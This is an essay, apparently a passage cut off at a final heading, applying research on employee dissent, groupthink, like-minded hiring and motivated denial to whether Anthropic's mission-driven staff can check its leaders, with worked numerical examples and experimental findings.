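Employees can change a decision without saying anything. The economists Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar showed how in *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (2009). In their model, a leader chooses a project and an employee carries it out. The leader knows more about which project is likely to work, but both have favourites. The employee tries harder on a project they like, and effort makes success more likely. A leader tempted by a pet project therefore has to consider whether the employee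 will work hard on it.

The three economists found two benefits when leader and employee prefer different projects. The leader relies more on evidence, because personal preference alone won't motivate the employee. The leader's choices also become more credible, because employees can infer that an unpopular decision had good evidence behind it. The drawback is that employees sometimes have to do work they don't believe in, and do it less well.

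This example simplifies their model and uses invented numbers. A company must either ship an AI model now or wait and do more safety work. One of these is the right project, which is worth 100 if it succeeds, and the other is worth nothing. The leader gains an extra 40 if shipping succeeds, perhaps in prestige. The right project succeeds with probability 0.9 if the staff are willing and 0.5 if they are not.

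Let p be the chance that shipping is right, given everything the leader knows. The leader compares two values:

value of shipping = p × chance of success × 140

value of waiting = (1 − p) × chance of success × 100

If the staff favour waiting, shipping is worth p × 0.5 × 140, or 70p, to the leader, and waiting is worth (1 − p) × 0.9 × 100, or 90(1 − p). The leader ships if 70p is greater than 90(1 − p), which happens when p is above 90 ÷ 160, or about 0.56. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

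| Staff and leader | Value of shipping | Value of waiting | Leader ships if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Staff favour shipping** | 126p | 50(1 − p) | 0.28 |
| **Staff are willing either way** | 126p | 90(1 − p) | 0.42 |
| **Staff favour waiting** | 70p | 90(1 − p) | 0.56 |
| **Staff are willing either way, leader has no bias** | 90p | 90(1 − p) | 0.50 |

With staff who will work hard on anything, the biased leader sometimes ships when waiting is more likely to be right, for example when p is 0.45. Staff who favour waiting prevent this but overcorrect a little, because the leader now also waits when p is 0.53 and shipping is the better bet. Staff who favour shipping make the leader's bias much worse, and the leader will ship even if there is a 70% chance that it is a mistake.

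On these numbers, the company would earn more on average by putting up with the leader's bias than by correcting it with staff who favour waiting. When p is 0.8, the leader ships whatever the staff think. The company can then expect to earn 72 if they are willing (0.8 × 0.9 × 100) but only 40 if they favour waiting (0.8 × 0.5 × 100). If all values of p are equally likely, it earns an average of about 67 with staff who are willing either way and 53 with staff who favour waiting.

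This changes if shipping by mistake does harm instead of just earning nothing. If the leader ignores that harm, staff who favour waiting are worth the lost effort when a mistaken launch does more than 180 in damage, nearly twice what the right project earns. Few ordinary products are that dangerous. But if Anthropic's own warnings about AI are right, the lost effort is small compared with the benefit of avoiding a bad launch.

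This kind of check is very hard to see from outside. If a leader expects staff to be unenthusiastic and decides to wait, nobody objects or resigns, and there is no record of a dispute. But the leader has to know what staff think, which is one reason the surveys that Dario Amodei responds to on Slack may matter.

Employees' reluctance gives them power only if the company needs their effort, so the check also weakens as AI does more of the work, as Claude already does at Anthropic. Suppose AI did so much that the right project succeeded with probability 0.8 even if the staff were unwilling. The leader's threshold for shipping would then be 0.39 if staff favoured shipping and 0.45 if they favoured waiting, so the staff's opinion would hardly matter.

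### The same staff, two different mistakes

Suppose Anthropic's leaders drift towards revenue and want to ship a model before its safeguards are ready. Staff who believe in the mission are the better check here because they will favour waiting, so the leaders need a p of at least 0.56. Employees who came for the salary may be willing to work on either project, in which case a p of 0.42 is enough.

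Now suppose the leaders haven't drifted, and their mistake is the race to the top. The extra 40 is then the value they wrongly place on keeping Anthropic at the frontier. Staff who hold the strategy belief see the same value and favour shipping too, so the leaders ship whenever p is above 0.28. The leaders would have been more careful if their employees hadn't much cared what they worked on.

So the model supports either side of the argument about Anthropic, depending on the mistake. People who believe in the mission but doubt the strategy would favour waiting in both cases, but the company would lose effort whenever the leaders were right to ship.

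### Could the leaders deceive people who quit OpenAI?

Staff can only resist a bad project if they know what it is. In 2025 Thomas joined a discussion on the forum LessWrong about whether Anthropic's employees should trust its leaders. Another commenter had suggested that either the leaders were still pursuing the mission, or they had stopped and were using their persuasiveness, and information that employees lacked, to convince staff that everything they did was for it.

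Thomas thought it "extremely implausible" that the leaders were coordinating to deceive staff like this. One reason he gave was that the organisation is "peppered with the kinds of people who have quit OpenAI in protest", which would make a conspiracy hard to keep up.

It is reasonable to think that hiring people who have quit a job over their leaders' conduct makes a large conspiracy harder to sustain. They have shown that they will leave over it, which is better evidence than anything they could say in an interview. Secrets also get harder to keep as more people learn them. If each person who knows a secret has an independent 10% chance of exposing it, it has a 59% chance of surviving when five people know and a 4% chance when 30 do. But people can only expose what they know about, so a researcher who once quit OpenAI in protest can't expose a conversation between two executives if neither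 of them mentions it.

Such people can also take a long time to act. Jan Leike joined OpenAI in early 2021, just after Anthropic's founders had left it over safety, and stayed for more than three years before resigning with a similar complaint. He may have had good reasons to stay, including the chance to improve things from inside, but his example suggests that a company can employ someone with high standards for years before they leave.

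People who left OpenAI may be even slower to suspect Anthropic. Many of them chose it because they thought its leaders, who had also quit OpenAI, were more trustworthy. To leave again, they would have to conclude that they had misjudged a second company. But they have also seen what broken commitments look like and know they can find another job, so their experience could make them either less or more likely to hold Anthropic's leaders to account.

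Thomas doesn't claim that these colleagues would catch every problem. He thinks the more plausible danger is that Anthropic's leaders mean well and still damage the mission. They might have biased beliefs about what would help it, or report events selectively, without feeling that they're deceiving anyone. They might not consider the consequences of a decision, or carry it out badly. Less committed employees might also act without enough oversight.

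Having staff who quit OpenAI helps much less with most of these problems. If an executive sincerely believes a flattering account of a decision, there is no plot to leak, and a listener with the same beliefs will probably find the account convincing. Thomas says his own biases come from his social environment, his stable, high-status job and the feeling of being in the know. Colleagues from OpenAI have the same sort of job and much the same social circle.

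He suggests that employees ask which people they can trust to run a project well, what biases affect their part of the company, and whether its failures are bad enough that their own work there makes the world worse. Someone who left OpenAI over broken promises may be very good at noticing when Anthropic breaks one. But before joining, they had to decide whether Anthropic should be building frontier AI, and they have had a reason to defend that decision ever since.

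## Why might shared belief turn scrutiny into rationalisation?

An employee who wants to defend their decision to join Anthropic does little harm if colleagues argue back. But those colleagues also decided to join, so there may be nobody with a reason to argue. Psychologists and economists have competing theories of how such a group goes wrong. Its members may be afraid to speak up, unwilling to see problems, or too similar to notice them.

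### Janis's groupthink model

The psychologist Irving Janis wanted to know how able, well-informed advisers had approved disastrous policies. He studied US government failures, including the lack of preparation for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the Bay of Pigs, a failed landing of Cuban exiles in 1961. For comparison, he also studied two decisions he thought the government had made well, the Marshall Plan and the response to the Cuban missile crisis.

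Janis blamed the bad decisions on groupthink, a word he chose to sound like something from Orwell's *1984*. He wrote in *Group think* that members of a group in this state avoid judging their leaders' or colleagues' ideas harshly, "even in their own thinking". So groupthink, as he described it, affects members' private judgment as well as what they say in meetings.

*Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) sets out Janis's model as a causal chain. Certain conditions, called antecedents, make a group seek agreement. This produces eight symptoms and seven defects in how the group decides, which make a good outcome unlikely. *Alive and well after 25 years* (Esser) lists four antecedents in the 1972 version: cohesion, insulation from outsiders, a leader who isn't impartial, and a lack of methodical procedures. By 1982 Janis had added similarity among the members and two kinds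 of stress. Anthropic plainly meets some of these conditions, but an outsider would need evidence from inside the company to judge others.

| Antecedent | Does Anthropic meet it? |
|---|---|
| **Cohesion** | Probably, though rapid growth may have weakened it |
| **Similar members** | Probably in values, because every candidate has a culture interview; less clearly in views on strategy |
| **Insulation** | Unclear; staff can read plenty of outside criticism, but outsiders can't comment on decisions they don't know about |
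| **Partial leader** | Unclear; Dario Amodei argues for the strategy every two weeks, but he may or may not reveal his preference while a decision is still open |
| **No methodical procedures** | Unclear; Anthropic has written safety rules, but it has also loosened some of them |
| **Outside threat, with little hope of a better plan than the leader's** | Plausibly, because of the race with other AI companies |
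| **Low self-esteem after failures, or because of a hard task or moral dilemma** | Failure seems an unlikely cause at such a successful company; a moral dilemma is more plausible |

Janis thought a group was under particular stress when its members saw no morally correct alternative. The race to the top puts people in roughly that position, since they must either build something dangerous or leave it to someone less careful. Someone who feels trapped like this has a strong motive to stop reconsidering the options.

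Hiring for the mission supplies only cohesion and similarity. Janis also had small groups in mind, such as a president and a few advisers, so 5,000 employees are not an obvious example. Anthropic's seven co-founders would be a closer match, but the culture interview did not select them. If groupthink is a danger among the founders, the interview matters mostly because it determines who else is there to challenge them.

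### Belief in the group's own morality

Janis sorted his eight symptoms of groupthink into three types. First, members overestimate the group, believing it is invulnerable and inherently moral. Second, they close their minds, rationalising warnings away together and stereotyping outsiders. Third, they press each other to conform. Some censor themselves, members mistake silence for unanimity, the group pressures anyone who dissents, and self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information out. The group then considers few alternatives, neglects the risks of the option it prefers and makes no plan for failure.

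Belief in the group's own morality is the symptom closest to the charge against Anthropic. Thompson describes it when he argues that the company's faith in its commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business. A group that is sure of its own goodness can start judging decisions by who makes them. A release that would look reckless from OpenAI can then look like a calculated risk from Anthropic.

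One could test for this by describing a real decision to Anthropic's staff with the company's name changed. If they object to a rival loosening a safety rule but accept the same change at Anthropic, they are relying on the company's character to excuse its conduct. A company's record is some evidence of how it will use its discretion, so a small gap between the two answers would be reasonable, but a large one would be hard to explain by its record.

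The illusion of invulnerability does not fit Anthropic well. Its prospectus warns investors about existential risk, and Evan Hubinger has said publicly that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Hubinger's admission is about Anthropic's own handling of AI, which matters because people can find AI terrifying and still be overconfident about how their company handles it.

This counts against a diagnosis of groupthink in Janis's sense. Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022) notes that Janis required practically all of the symptoms to appear, along with the antecedents and the defects in decision-making. Aldag adds that Janis meant the theory for decisions under severe stress, which might cover a rushed response to a rival's launch but not an ordinary product meeting. The theory has also done poorly in experiments. Critics who accuse Anthropic of groupthink usually mean only that its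 staff agree too readily, which doesn't depend on Janis's whole model.

### How a workforce becomes more alike

Janis started with groups that were already cohesive, while the psychologist Benjamin Schneider was interested in how such groups form. In *The People Make the Place*, Schneider (1987) argued that an organisation's character depends on its people, and that three processes determine who those people are. People are drawn to organisations that resemble them (attraction), organisations choose people who resemble the current staff (selection), and people who don't fit leave (attrition). Schneider and his colleagues predicted that staff would become more and more alike, which would harm the organisation in the long run by making it ingrown and resistant to change.

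Attrition can increase agreement without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 700 of a company's 1,000 employees hold the strategy belief and 300 doubt it. Each year 5% of the believers and 20% of the doubters leave, and the company replaces nobody. After three years about 600 believers and 154 doubters remain, so the believers' share has risen from 70% to about 80%. An executive who surveyed the staff each year might conclude that doubters were being persuaded.

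There is some evidence that organisations collect similar people. Schneider, Smith and colleagues, in *Personality and organizations*, analysed about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that managers' personalities varied with the organisation they worked for. The evidence that people are drawn to organisations that share their values is weaker. Billsberry (2004), in *ASA theory*, compared the values of 621 applicants to nine British utility companies with those of people seeking similar work elsewhere. The applicants seemed to be choosing a type of work, and after allowing for that, Billsberry found no sign that shared values drew them to particular companies. This may not hold for Anthropic, which advertises its philosophy on its careers page, because few people apply to a utility company for its philosophy. Even so, many of Anthropic's applicants may mainly want to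 work on the best AI models and be just as happy at a rival.

Schneider's theory doesn't fit Anthropic very well in two respects. It is about values and personality, and people with the same values can disagree about whether rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices. If the staff share a habit of looking for danger, more similarity could even mean more scrutiny. Anthropic hasn't resisted change either, since by Shaya Zarkesh's account it abandoned its early caution about capabilities research. A critic could answer that a uniform staff made this shift easier because few people opposed it, but that is almost the opposite of what Schneider and his colleagues predicted.

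### Why a sensible company would want agreement

The economist Eric Van den Steen showed why organisations might choose similarity, which Schneider made sound like something that happens to them. In a 2010 paper, he argued that people like to work with those who share their beliefs because they expect such colleagues to make the right decisions. An interviewer at Anthropic who is convinced by the race to the top may therefore favour candidates who agree with it, without looking for yes-men, because those candidates will seem to have good judgement.

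Van den Steen (2010), in *Culture Clash*, worked out what a firm gains and loses when its people share beliefs. Managers delegate more and monitor less, because they expect employees to do what they would have done. Employees are more satisfied and put more effort into carrying out decisions. People coordinate faster, communicate more and spend less time trying to influence each other. But they also experiment less and collect less information.

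One reason is that people who share a belief have less incentive to test it. In an invented example, an executive is 80% sure that rivals copy Anthropic's safety practices, a colleague is only 30% sure, and an expensive study would settle the matter. The executive sees an 80% chance that the study will convince the colleague, and the colleague sees a 70% chance that it will convince the executive, so both have a reason to pay for it. If both were 80% sure, neither would have anyone to convince. The study's only use would be to reveal that they were both wrong, which each considers unlikely.

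For an internal check, the most important part of Van den Steen's theory is that some studies may never be done. In Augustin Landier, David Sraer and David Thesmar's model, a leader whose staff favour a different project has to rely more on evidence. Van den Steen's result suggests that when everyone favours the same project, there may be less evidence to rely on, even if nobody hides anything.

Anthropic employs people to investigate how its own models could go wrong. Its staff disagree about how dangerous Claude is and what would make it safer, so they have strong reason to find out. They are much closer to agreement on whether a safety-minded company should be at the frontier. If Van den Steen is right, we would expect Anthropic to spend heavily on testing Claude and very little on finding out whether its rivals really follow its lead. Someone with access to its budget could check this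 prediction.

### When other people's denial is catching

In Van den Steen's theory, people neglect evidence because they don't expect to learn much from it. In *Groupthink* (2013), the Princeton economist Roland Bénabou considers people who neglect evidence because it would upset them, and asks when this kind of wishful thinking spreads.

In his model, several people work on a joint project and all receive the same news about it. If the news is bad, each of them can accept it or deny it, perhaps by explaining it away or just not thinking about it. Denial, which doesn't have to be conscious, lets them feel hopeful until the results come in, but it leads them to keep working on a project they should have dropped.

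Whether you are more tempted to accept bad news or deny it depends on how others respond to it. Sometimes their overoptimism helps. If your football team is losing and your teammates refuse to believe it, they will keep running, and the bad news is easier to accept because they may yet save the match. In other cases their overoptimism does harm. If your bank's investments are going bad and your colleagues refuse to believe it, they will buy more of them, which makes the truth worse and gives you more reason to avoid it. Bénabou calls this the "Mutually Assured Delusion" principle.

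Here is a much simpler example than Bénabou's own, with invented numbers. You and your ten colleagues have all received a true warning that your project is dangerous. If you accept the warning, you suffer 0.5 units of dread for each colleague who carries on regardless. If you deny it, you feel fine now but suffer 3 units later for your mistake.

| Colleagues who carry on | Cost of facing the warning | Cost of denying it | Cheaper choice |
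|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | 3 | Face it |
| **2** | 1 | 3 | Face it |
| **6** | 3 | 3 | No difference |
| **10** | 5 | 3 | Deny it |

You are better off facing the warning if only two colleagues carry on, but better off in denial if all ten do. Everyone makes the same calculation, so either general candour or general denial can persist. In this example, everyone loses 3 under general denial and nothing under general candour, yet no one in denial gains by being the only one to face the truth.

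Bénabou gives an exact condition for when a group could settle into either state:

(1 − q) × (H − L) < (1 − a) × (−L)

q is the chance of good news, H is the project's value if the news is good, and L is its value if the news is bad, which is negative because carrying on does harm. The last term, 1 − a, is the share of each person's results that depends on what the others do. Suppose q is 0.8, H is 10 and L is −5. The left side is 0.2 × 15, or 3, and the right side is 5 × (1 − a). If everyone is moderately sensitive to dread, both states are possible when more than 60% of each person's results depend on other people. People who hardly feel dread will face the truth whatever the others do, and people who feel it very strongly will avoid the truth whatever the others do.

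Leaders have more influence than anyone else because their mistakes do more harm. In the example, suppose one of your ten colleagues is the chief executive, who causes you 4 units of dread by carrying on, while each of the other nine causes only 0.1. If the chief executive is in denial, facing the warning brings you at least 4 units of dread, so you will deny it whatever the others do. If the chief executive faces the warning, facing it yourself brings you at most 0.9 units, so you will face it too. Bénabou finds the same pattern in hierarchies, where both realism and delusion "trickle down" from the top.

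The projects Bénabou considers most at risk involve new, complex technology that will probably be profitable but has a small chance of disaster, and the people working on them have few ways to escape the consequences. Frontier AI comes close to fitting this description, since resigning would not protect a researcher from an AI catastrophe. Bénabou gives global warming as an example of a problem that traps people in this way.

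### Can people who discuss catastrophe be in denial?

Bénabou's theory has an obvious difficulty with Anthropic. People in denial about a danger don't usually put it in the prospectus.

A supporter of Anthropic's hiring could use the theory to defend it. A group can settle into candour as well as denial, and the outcome may depend on how many members face bad news at the start. If the culture interview picks people who can face the prospect of human extinction, it could keep the number in denial below the tipping point, which is six in the example. Amodei also talks about the danger, and candour, like denial, spreads from leaders to their staff.

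But a person can face one frightening fact and avoid another. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because AI is dangerous, so hearing it again makes their work seem more important. For someone who took the job to make AI safer, it is more painful to consider that the job may be making AI more dangerous. If it is, each colleague who carries on makes the situation worse by adding to the harm, as Bénabou's theory requires.

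This version of the theory fits Zarkesh's account of his own motivated reasoning, since he never stopped worrying about AI. But it is hard to disprove, because whatever Anthropic's staff discuss openly, a critic can say they are in denial about something else. For the accusation to be useful, the critic has to name a particular belief in advance, such as the belief that rivals follow Anthropic's lead, and predict how people in denial would respond to evidence against it.

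Denial also affects how people treat a colleague who insists on the bad news. Once people have committed themselves to a hopeful view, they may refuse to hear a warning or turn on the person giving it, though they would have welcomed it before they started. Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. The theory predicts that Anthropic's researchers would respond much more coldly to an employee who says the company shouldn't exist than to one who says Claude has a dangerous flaw, because the flaw is a problem they can solve, while the other criticism implies that their work has done harm.

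### Three routes to the same agreement

Suppose Amodei proposes training a larger model and everyone in the room agrees. They may be sincerely persuaded, they may be keeping their doubts to themselves, or they may believe the proposal is right because they want it to be.

The innocent explanation is that the staff have heard the arguments, considered the objections and sincerely decided that he is right. In that case they could still be wrong, but they wouldn't have rationalised anything, and better evidence would change their minds.

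Self-censorship means that some people in the room disagree but don't say so. Aldag mentions an old idea called pluralistic ignorance, in which each person who disagrees keeps quiet because they believe they are the only one. A room can therefore look unanimous even when most people in it have doubts.

Li and Van den Steen (2020) argue in *Birds of a Feather* that when most people in a group share a belief, norms grow up around it, and people may enforce those norms even when they privately disagree. This happens because people can't see each other's beliefs, so they judge each other by their actions. At a company that hires for its mission, an employee who questions the strategy may seem not to care about the mission. A colleague with the same doubts might then criticise that employee to avoid the same suspicion.

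People with motivated beliefs really do agree, so they have nothing to hide, but their agreement depends on what they would like to be true. Bénabou doubts that fear of the boss can explain most corporate disasters, because frightened employees should still act on their real beliefs when nobody is watching. Employees at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, held on average 58% of their pension savings in company stock. They could have moved the money at nearly any time, and most never did.

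The same test wouldn't work at Anthropic, because its shares could rise for years while its strategy made the world less safe. An employee might therefore keep them whatever they thought of the strategy. Enron employees who knew the truth had a strong reason to sell, since the shares were bound to fall once it came out. The advice Anthropic staff give in private would reveal more, such as what they tell a close friend who asks whether to take a job there.

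Other evidence could separate the three routes more cleanly.

| | Sincere persuasion | Self-censorship | Motivated belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anonymous survey** | Staff give the same answers as in public | Staff admit to more doubt than in public | Staff give the same answers as in public |
| **News about the strategy** | Bad news lowers confidence as much as equally strong good news raises it | Bad news lowers confidence in private, but public statements stay the same | Bad news lowers confidence less than good news raises it |
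| **After leaving** | Most people keep their opinion | People voice doubts they already had | People discover doubts they hadn't noticed |

An anonymous survey can detect self-censorship if staff trust that it is anonymous, but it can't distinguish sincere persuasion from motivated belief. Telling those apart requires watching how people respond to news. Bénabou cites an experiment in which David Eil and Justin Rao told people how they ranked on intelligence and looks. Participants adjusted their beliefs roughly as much as they should have after good news, but too little after bad news.

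Researchers could run a similar test at Anthropic by asking staff to write down how much their confidence in the race to the top would change if a rival adopted a safety rule like Anthropic's, and how much if a rival dropped one. Then they could wait for each to happen. Someone who credits Anthropic when a rival tightens its rules, but blames the market when a rival loosens them, is probably protecting the theory. Writing the answers down first makes it harder to invent that excuse afterwards.

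Testimony from people who have left is easier to get but less reliable. Zarkesh says he recognised his motivated reasoning only after he quit, which matches the last column of the table. But someone who has given up a job at Anthropic has a reason to remember their old beliefs as biased, because that helps justify leaving, just as someone who stays has a reason to think those beliefs sound.

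## What does research on like-minded and mission-driven groups show?

Researchers can study groups whose success they can measure, such as a committee choosing between job candidates when only one is the right choice. That way they don't have to rely on people's accounts of their own motives. They have also checked Janis's theory against historical decisions and followed start-ups for years to see how those that hired for cultural fit did.

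### Which parts of groupthink hold up

Janis built his theory from a handful of cases, so he may have seen what he expected to see. In 1992 the psychologist Philip Tetlock and four colleagues checked his work with a more systematic method, in what Esser considers the most rigorous of the historical studies. They studied Janis's seven cases and three more he had suggested. For each group, they sorted a fixed set of statements by how well each one matched historians' accounts. They then compared the result with the pattern a perfect case of groupthink would produce.

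Their results matched Janis's verdict on all seven of his cases. They also classed Neville Chamberlain's appeasement of Nazi Germany as groupthink, but not President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages from Iran in 1980. That rescue failed badly, so a disaster doesn't prove that its planners fell into groupthink. The match with Janis is also weaker evidence than it seems, because historians who know that a decision failed may describe the meetings before it more harshly.

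Other researchers tested parts of the theory in the laboratory. The table shows how well the evidence supported Janis's main conditions as of 1998, when Esser reviewed the historical research and eleven laboratory studies.

| Condition | Historical cases | Laboratory studies |
|---|---|---|
| **Cohesion** | Weak link or none | No effect, or mixed results |
| **Leader who promotes one option** | Among the best predictors | Fairly consistent support |
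| **No methodical procedures** | Linked to agreement-seeking | Some support |
| **Insulation from outsiders** | Among the best predictors | Mixed results from one study |
| **Similar members** | Among the best predictors in one reanalysis | Not tested |
| **Stress** | No clear link | Some support |

Cohesion, which Janis thought was the most important condition for groupthink, had the weakest support. In three of the studies, members of cohesive groups censored themselves less than members of loose ones, the opposite of what he expected. This makes sense if people find it easier to disagree with friends than with strangers. But in one of those three studies, cohesive groups were also more confident in their decisions and thought them less risky. A company's staff could likewise speak frankly to each other and still be overconfident.

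What holds a group together also seems to matter. In 1994, Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine laboratory studies and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found tentative evidence that cohesion does harm in larger groups when it comes from members simply liking one another, but not when it comes from commitment to the task or pride in the group. If this is right, Anthropic's interviewers take less risk when they select for commitment to the mission than when they select people whose company they would enjoy.

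The findings on leaders are more worrying for Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, addresses everyone at the company every two weeks. In one experiment, groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to adopt the leader's preference when it was stated early. Their members privately agreed with the leader's solution less than members of other groups did. Amodei's talks carry the same risk while a decision is still open.

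The psychologist Clark McCauley reanalyzed eight decisions and found that similarity among group members, insulation and a leader who promotes one option best predicted groupthink. Of these conditions, similarity is the closest to hiring for the mission, but the evidence on it is thin because it comes from only those eight decisions.

Janis's full model has done no better since Esser's review. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions on people role-playing an invented decision. According to Aldag, two predictions held, and seven relationships were significant in the opposite direction. The other 14 showed no reliable effect.

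The psychologist Robert Baron argued in 2005 that groupthink happens in a far wider range of groups than Janis thought, as Rose notes. On this view, ordinary committees rush to agree and censor themselves even without a crisis or special closeness. Both cohesive and loose groups may therefore have the symptoms, which could explain why experiments find so little difference between them.

If Baron is right, Anthropic's staff could suffer from groupthink even though the company fits Janis's conditions poorly. But finding the symptoms there would not show that hiring for the mission caused them. An ordinary software company might have them too, so a fair test would compare Anthropic with one.

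### What like-minded groups choose to read

The psychologist Stefan Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues focused on whether group members already agreed before they met. In experiments published in 2000, groups made a preliminary decision, for example which of two countries to invest in. The researchers then offered them further material, such as experts' evaluations, with a short summary showing which side each item supported. The groups chose which items to read.

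Groups whose members all started with the same preference mainly asked for material that supported it. Individuals do this too, so in the third experiment the researchers worked out how biased each group would have been if it had just combined its members' individual requests. Like-minded groups were more biased than that, and groups with mixed opinions were less biased. So discussion itself made like-minded groups more one-sided.

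Such a group might still look at the other side when it has a practical reason to. Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008), in *Biased Information Search in Homogeneous Groups*, tested this at a German naval college with 44 groups of three trainee sergeants. The members of each group agreed about whether Germany should replace conscription with a professional army. After about ten minutes' discussion, each group could choose from ten articles, five on each side. Some groups expected to write an essay defending their decision, while others expected a written debate in which they would have to refute opposing arguments.

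On average, the groups asked for 2.3 articles that supported their view and 0.9 that opposed it. Those preparing for a debate were just as one-sided as those preparing an essay. The researchers repeated the experiment with 41 groups of students aged 16 to 18, who considered whether to cut a year from their education. This time, the students who expected a debate chose about equally from both sides.

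The researchers suspected that confidence explained the difference, and a further experiment supported this. Moderately confident groups looked for opposing arguments when they expected to need them, while highly confident groups looked for support regardless of the task. *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making* (Frey and Schulz-Hardt, 2001) reports that commitment to a decision also strengthens the bias in like-minded groups.

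Anthropic's staff often have to answer critics, which should give them a reason to read critics carefully. The naval experiment suggests that this isn't enough if they are already sure of the company's strategy. A colleague with Joe Carlsmith's doubts may help a team more than someone more convinced of the strategy. But the experiments ended once groups had chosen their articles, so they didn't test whether reading the other side would have changed any minds.

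### When nobody has the whole picture

A group with a one-sided reading list can still make a good decision, because its first choice may be right. Researchers test the quality of group decisions with a puzzle called a hidden profile. Each member knows only some of the facts, and those facts make a poor option look best. Members can find the right answer only by sharing what they know.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the method in 1985. In their experiment, 83% of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, but only 18% did when the facts were scattered among members. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the answer than groups with full information.

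In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked whether disagreement would help. They had 447 students, in groups of three, choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only six points per candidate, with three good and three bad for the best candidate and four good and two bad for each rival. In a pretest, only 11% of students who saw a partial file preferred the best candidate.

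The researchers asked students for their individual preferences and used the answers to form groups. They were able to analyse 135 of them.

| Members' preferences before discussion | Groups | Chose the best pilot |
|---|---|---|
| **All preferred the same wrong candidate** | 28 | 7% |
| **Disagreed, and all were wrong** | 46 | 26% |
| **Disagreed, and one was right** | 42 | 62% |
| **Everyone had the full facts** | 19 | 100% |

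The like-minded groups did worse than chance, since picking a name at random would have been right 25% of the time. They also finished sooner, after about 15 minutes compared with 26 for groups whose members disagreed, and mentioned 54% of the available facts compared with 71%. In one like-minded group, the members told each other whom they preferred, found that they agreed and stopped without discussing any facts. Anthropic praises its mission for letting people "act swiftly together", a description that also fits this group.

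The second row is the most useful for deciding whom to hire, because it suggests that dissenters can help even when they are wrong. But the difference between 7% and 26% is barely statistically significant, so the true benefit could be much smaller. Stasser and Titus looked for the same effect in 1985 and didn't find it, but their method of creating disagreement hadn't worked very well, so their result is also weak evidence. There is much stronger evidence that having somebody who is right helps.

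These students all wanted the airline to hire the best pilot, and each had a chance of winning a music voucher if their group succeeded. Their disagreements were about the candidates. The groups that did badly are like employees who all believe in Anthropic's strategy, while the groups that did better are like employees who share the mission but disagree about how to serve it. So the experiment gives a reason to keep people who doubt the strategy, but no reason to stop hiring for the mission.

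The share of doubters in a company matters because it affects how many teams include one. If 30% of staff have doubts and the company forms teams of three at random, about 66% of teams will include at least one doubter (1 − 0.7³). If doubters leave faster than believers and their share falls to 20%, only 49% of teams will, so about half will have no doubter even though one in five employees still has doubts.

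Professionals, like students, can do badly at this kind of task. In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (2021), Coffeng, van Steenbergen and colleagues gave a similar task to 47 groups of three paid board members from Dutch non-profit organisations, who had to choose a manager from three candidates. Only a fifth of the groups picked the best one, again worse than chance. Most chose the candidate the majority had preferred at the start. The board members were nevertheless satisfied with how they had decided.

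About half the groups also used a formal procedure, either listing pros and cons or making each member argue for one candidate. These groups felt they had weighed the options better, but their choices were no better. The board members worked for organisations with a social mission, which makes them a closer match for Anthropic than students are. But the experimenters didn't compare them with directors of ordinary companies, so it is unclear whether the mission made a difference.

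### Start-ups that hired for fit

The best-known evidence points against the idea that companies that hire for shared belief fail more often, as they should if shared belief led to poor decisions across the board. *Commitment Counts*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed 167 young technology firms in Silicon Valley from 1994. For *The Road Taken*, Baron, Burton and Hannan interviewed people at 100 of these firms about how the founders originally wanted to manage staff. This Baron is James Baron, a Stanford management researcher, not the psychologist Robert Baron.

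The researchers sorted firms by what tied employees to the company, how managers controlled the work and how the firm chose people. They found five common combinations, which they called blueprints. Firms with the "commitment" blueprint hired for cultural fit, hoped staff would feel they belonged, and relied on colleagues to keep each other in line. Firms with the "star" blueprint hired the most talented people they could find, gave them interesting work and left them alone.

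Commitment firms were the least likely to fail and the most likely to go public, but after that their market value grew more slowly than that of star firms, possibly because a close-knit staff who share a vision are very good at carrying it out but slow to replace it when the market changes. If Anthropic resembles these start-ups, its culture may have helped it most in its early years.

Changing the blueprint is risky too. Hsu, Baron and colleagues found in *When (Organizational) Change Hurts* that firms that changed it were three times more likely to fail than firms that kept it. Hannan, Baron and colleagues argue in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (2006) that a new blueprint destabilises a young company more than replacing its founding chief executive with an outsider does. Michael Hannan told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2007) that more bureaucratic models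 work better as a company grows, but that moving to them from a commitment or star model "proves to be dangerous".

Changing the blueprint may be less dangerous than it looks. Hannan also said that firms often changed how they managed employees in order to cut costs, sometimes under pressure from investors in a financial crisis. A firm that changes its blueprint in a crisis may fail because of the crisis rather than the change.

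The Stanford team also found that the extra resignations after a change came mostly from the longest-serving employees. If Anthropic relaxed its hiring standards and the people who joined for the mission left in disgust, it would damage its internal check by losing the employees most likely to notice further drift.

In *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002), the management scholar Jesper Sørensen studied whether larger companies with strong cultures had steadier financial results. He measured culture using ratings by executives elsewhere in each company's industry. Companies with strong cultures had steadier results in stable industries, but this advantage disappeared in volatile ones. Sørensen's explanation is that people in a strong culture are good at improving what they already do but explore fewer alternatives.

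Few industries are as volatile as AI, so Sørensen's evidence suggests that Anthropic should not expect its culture to keep it steady. But he and the Stanford team measured financial results, survival and share sales. A company could do well on all of these while making the world more dangerous, so this research is little help in judging whether Anthropic's staff would notice if its strategy were wrong. It does give the executives a commercial reason to keep hiring people who believe in the mission, whether or not those people ever act as a check on them.

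### When a good cause excuses bad conduct

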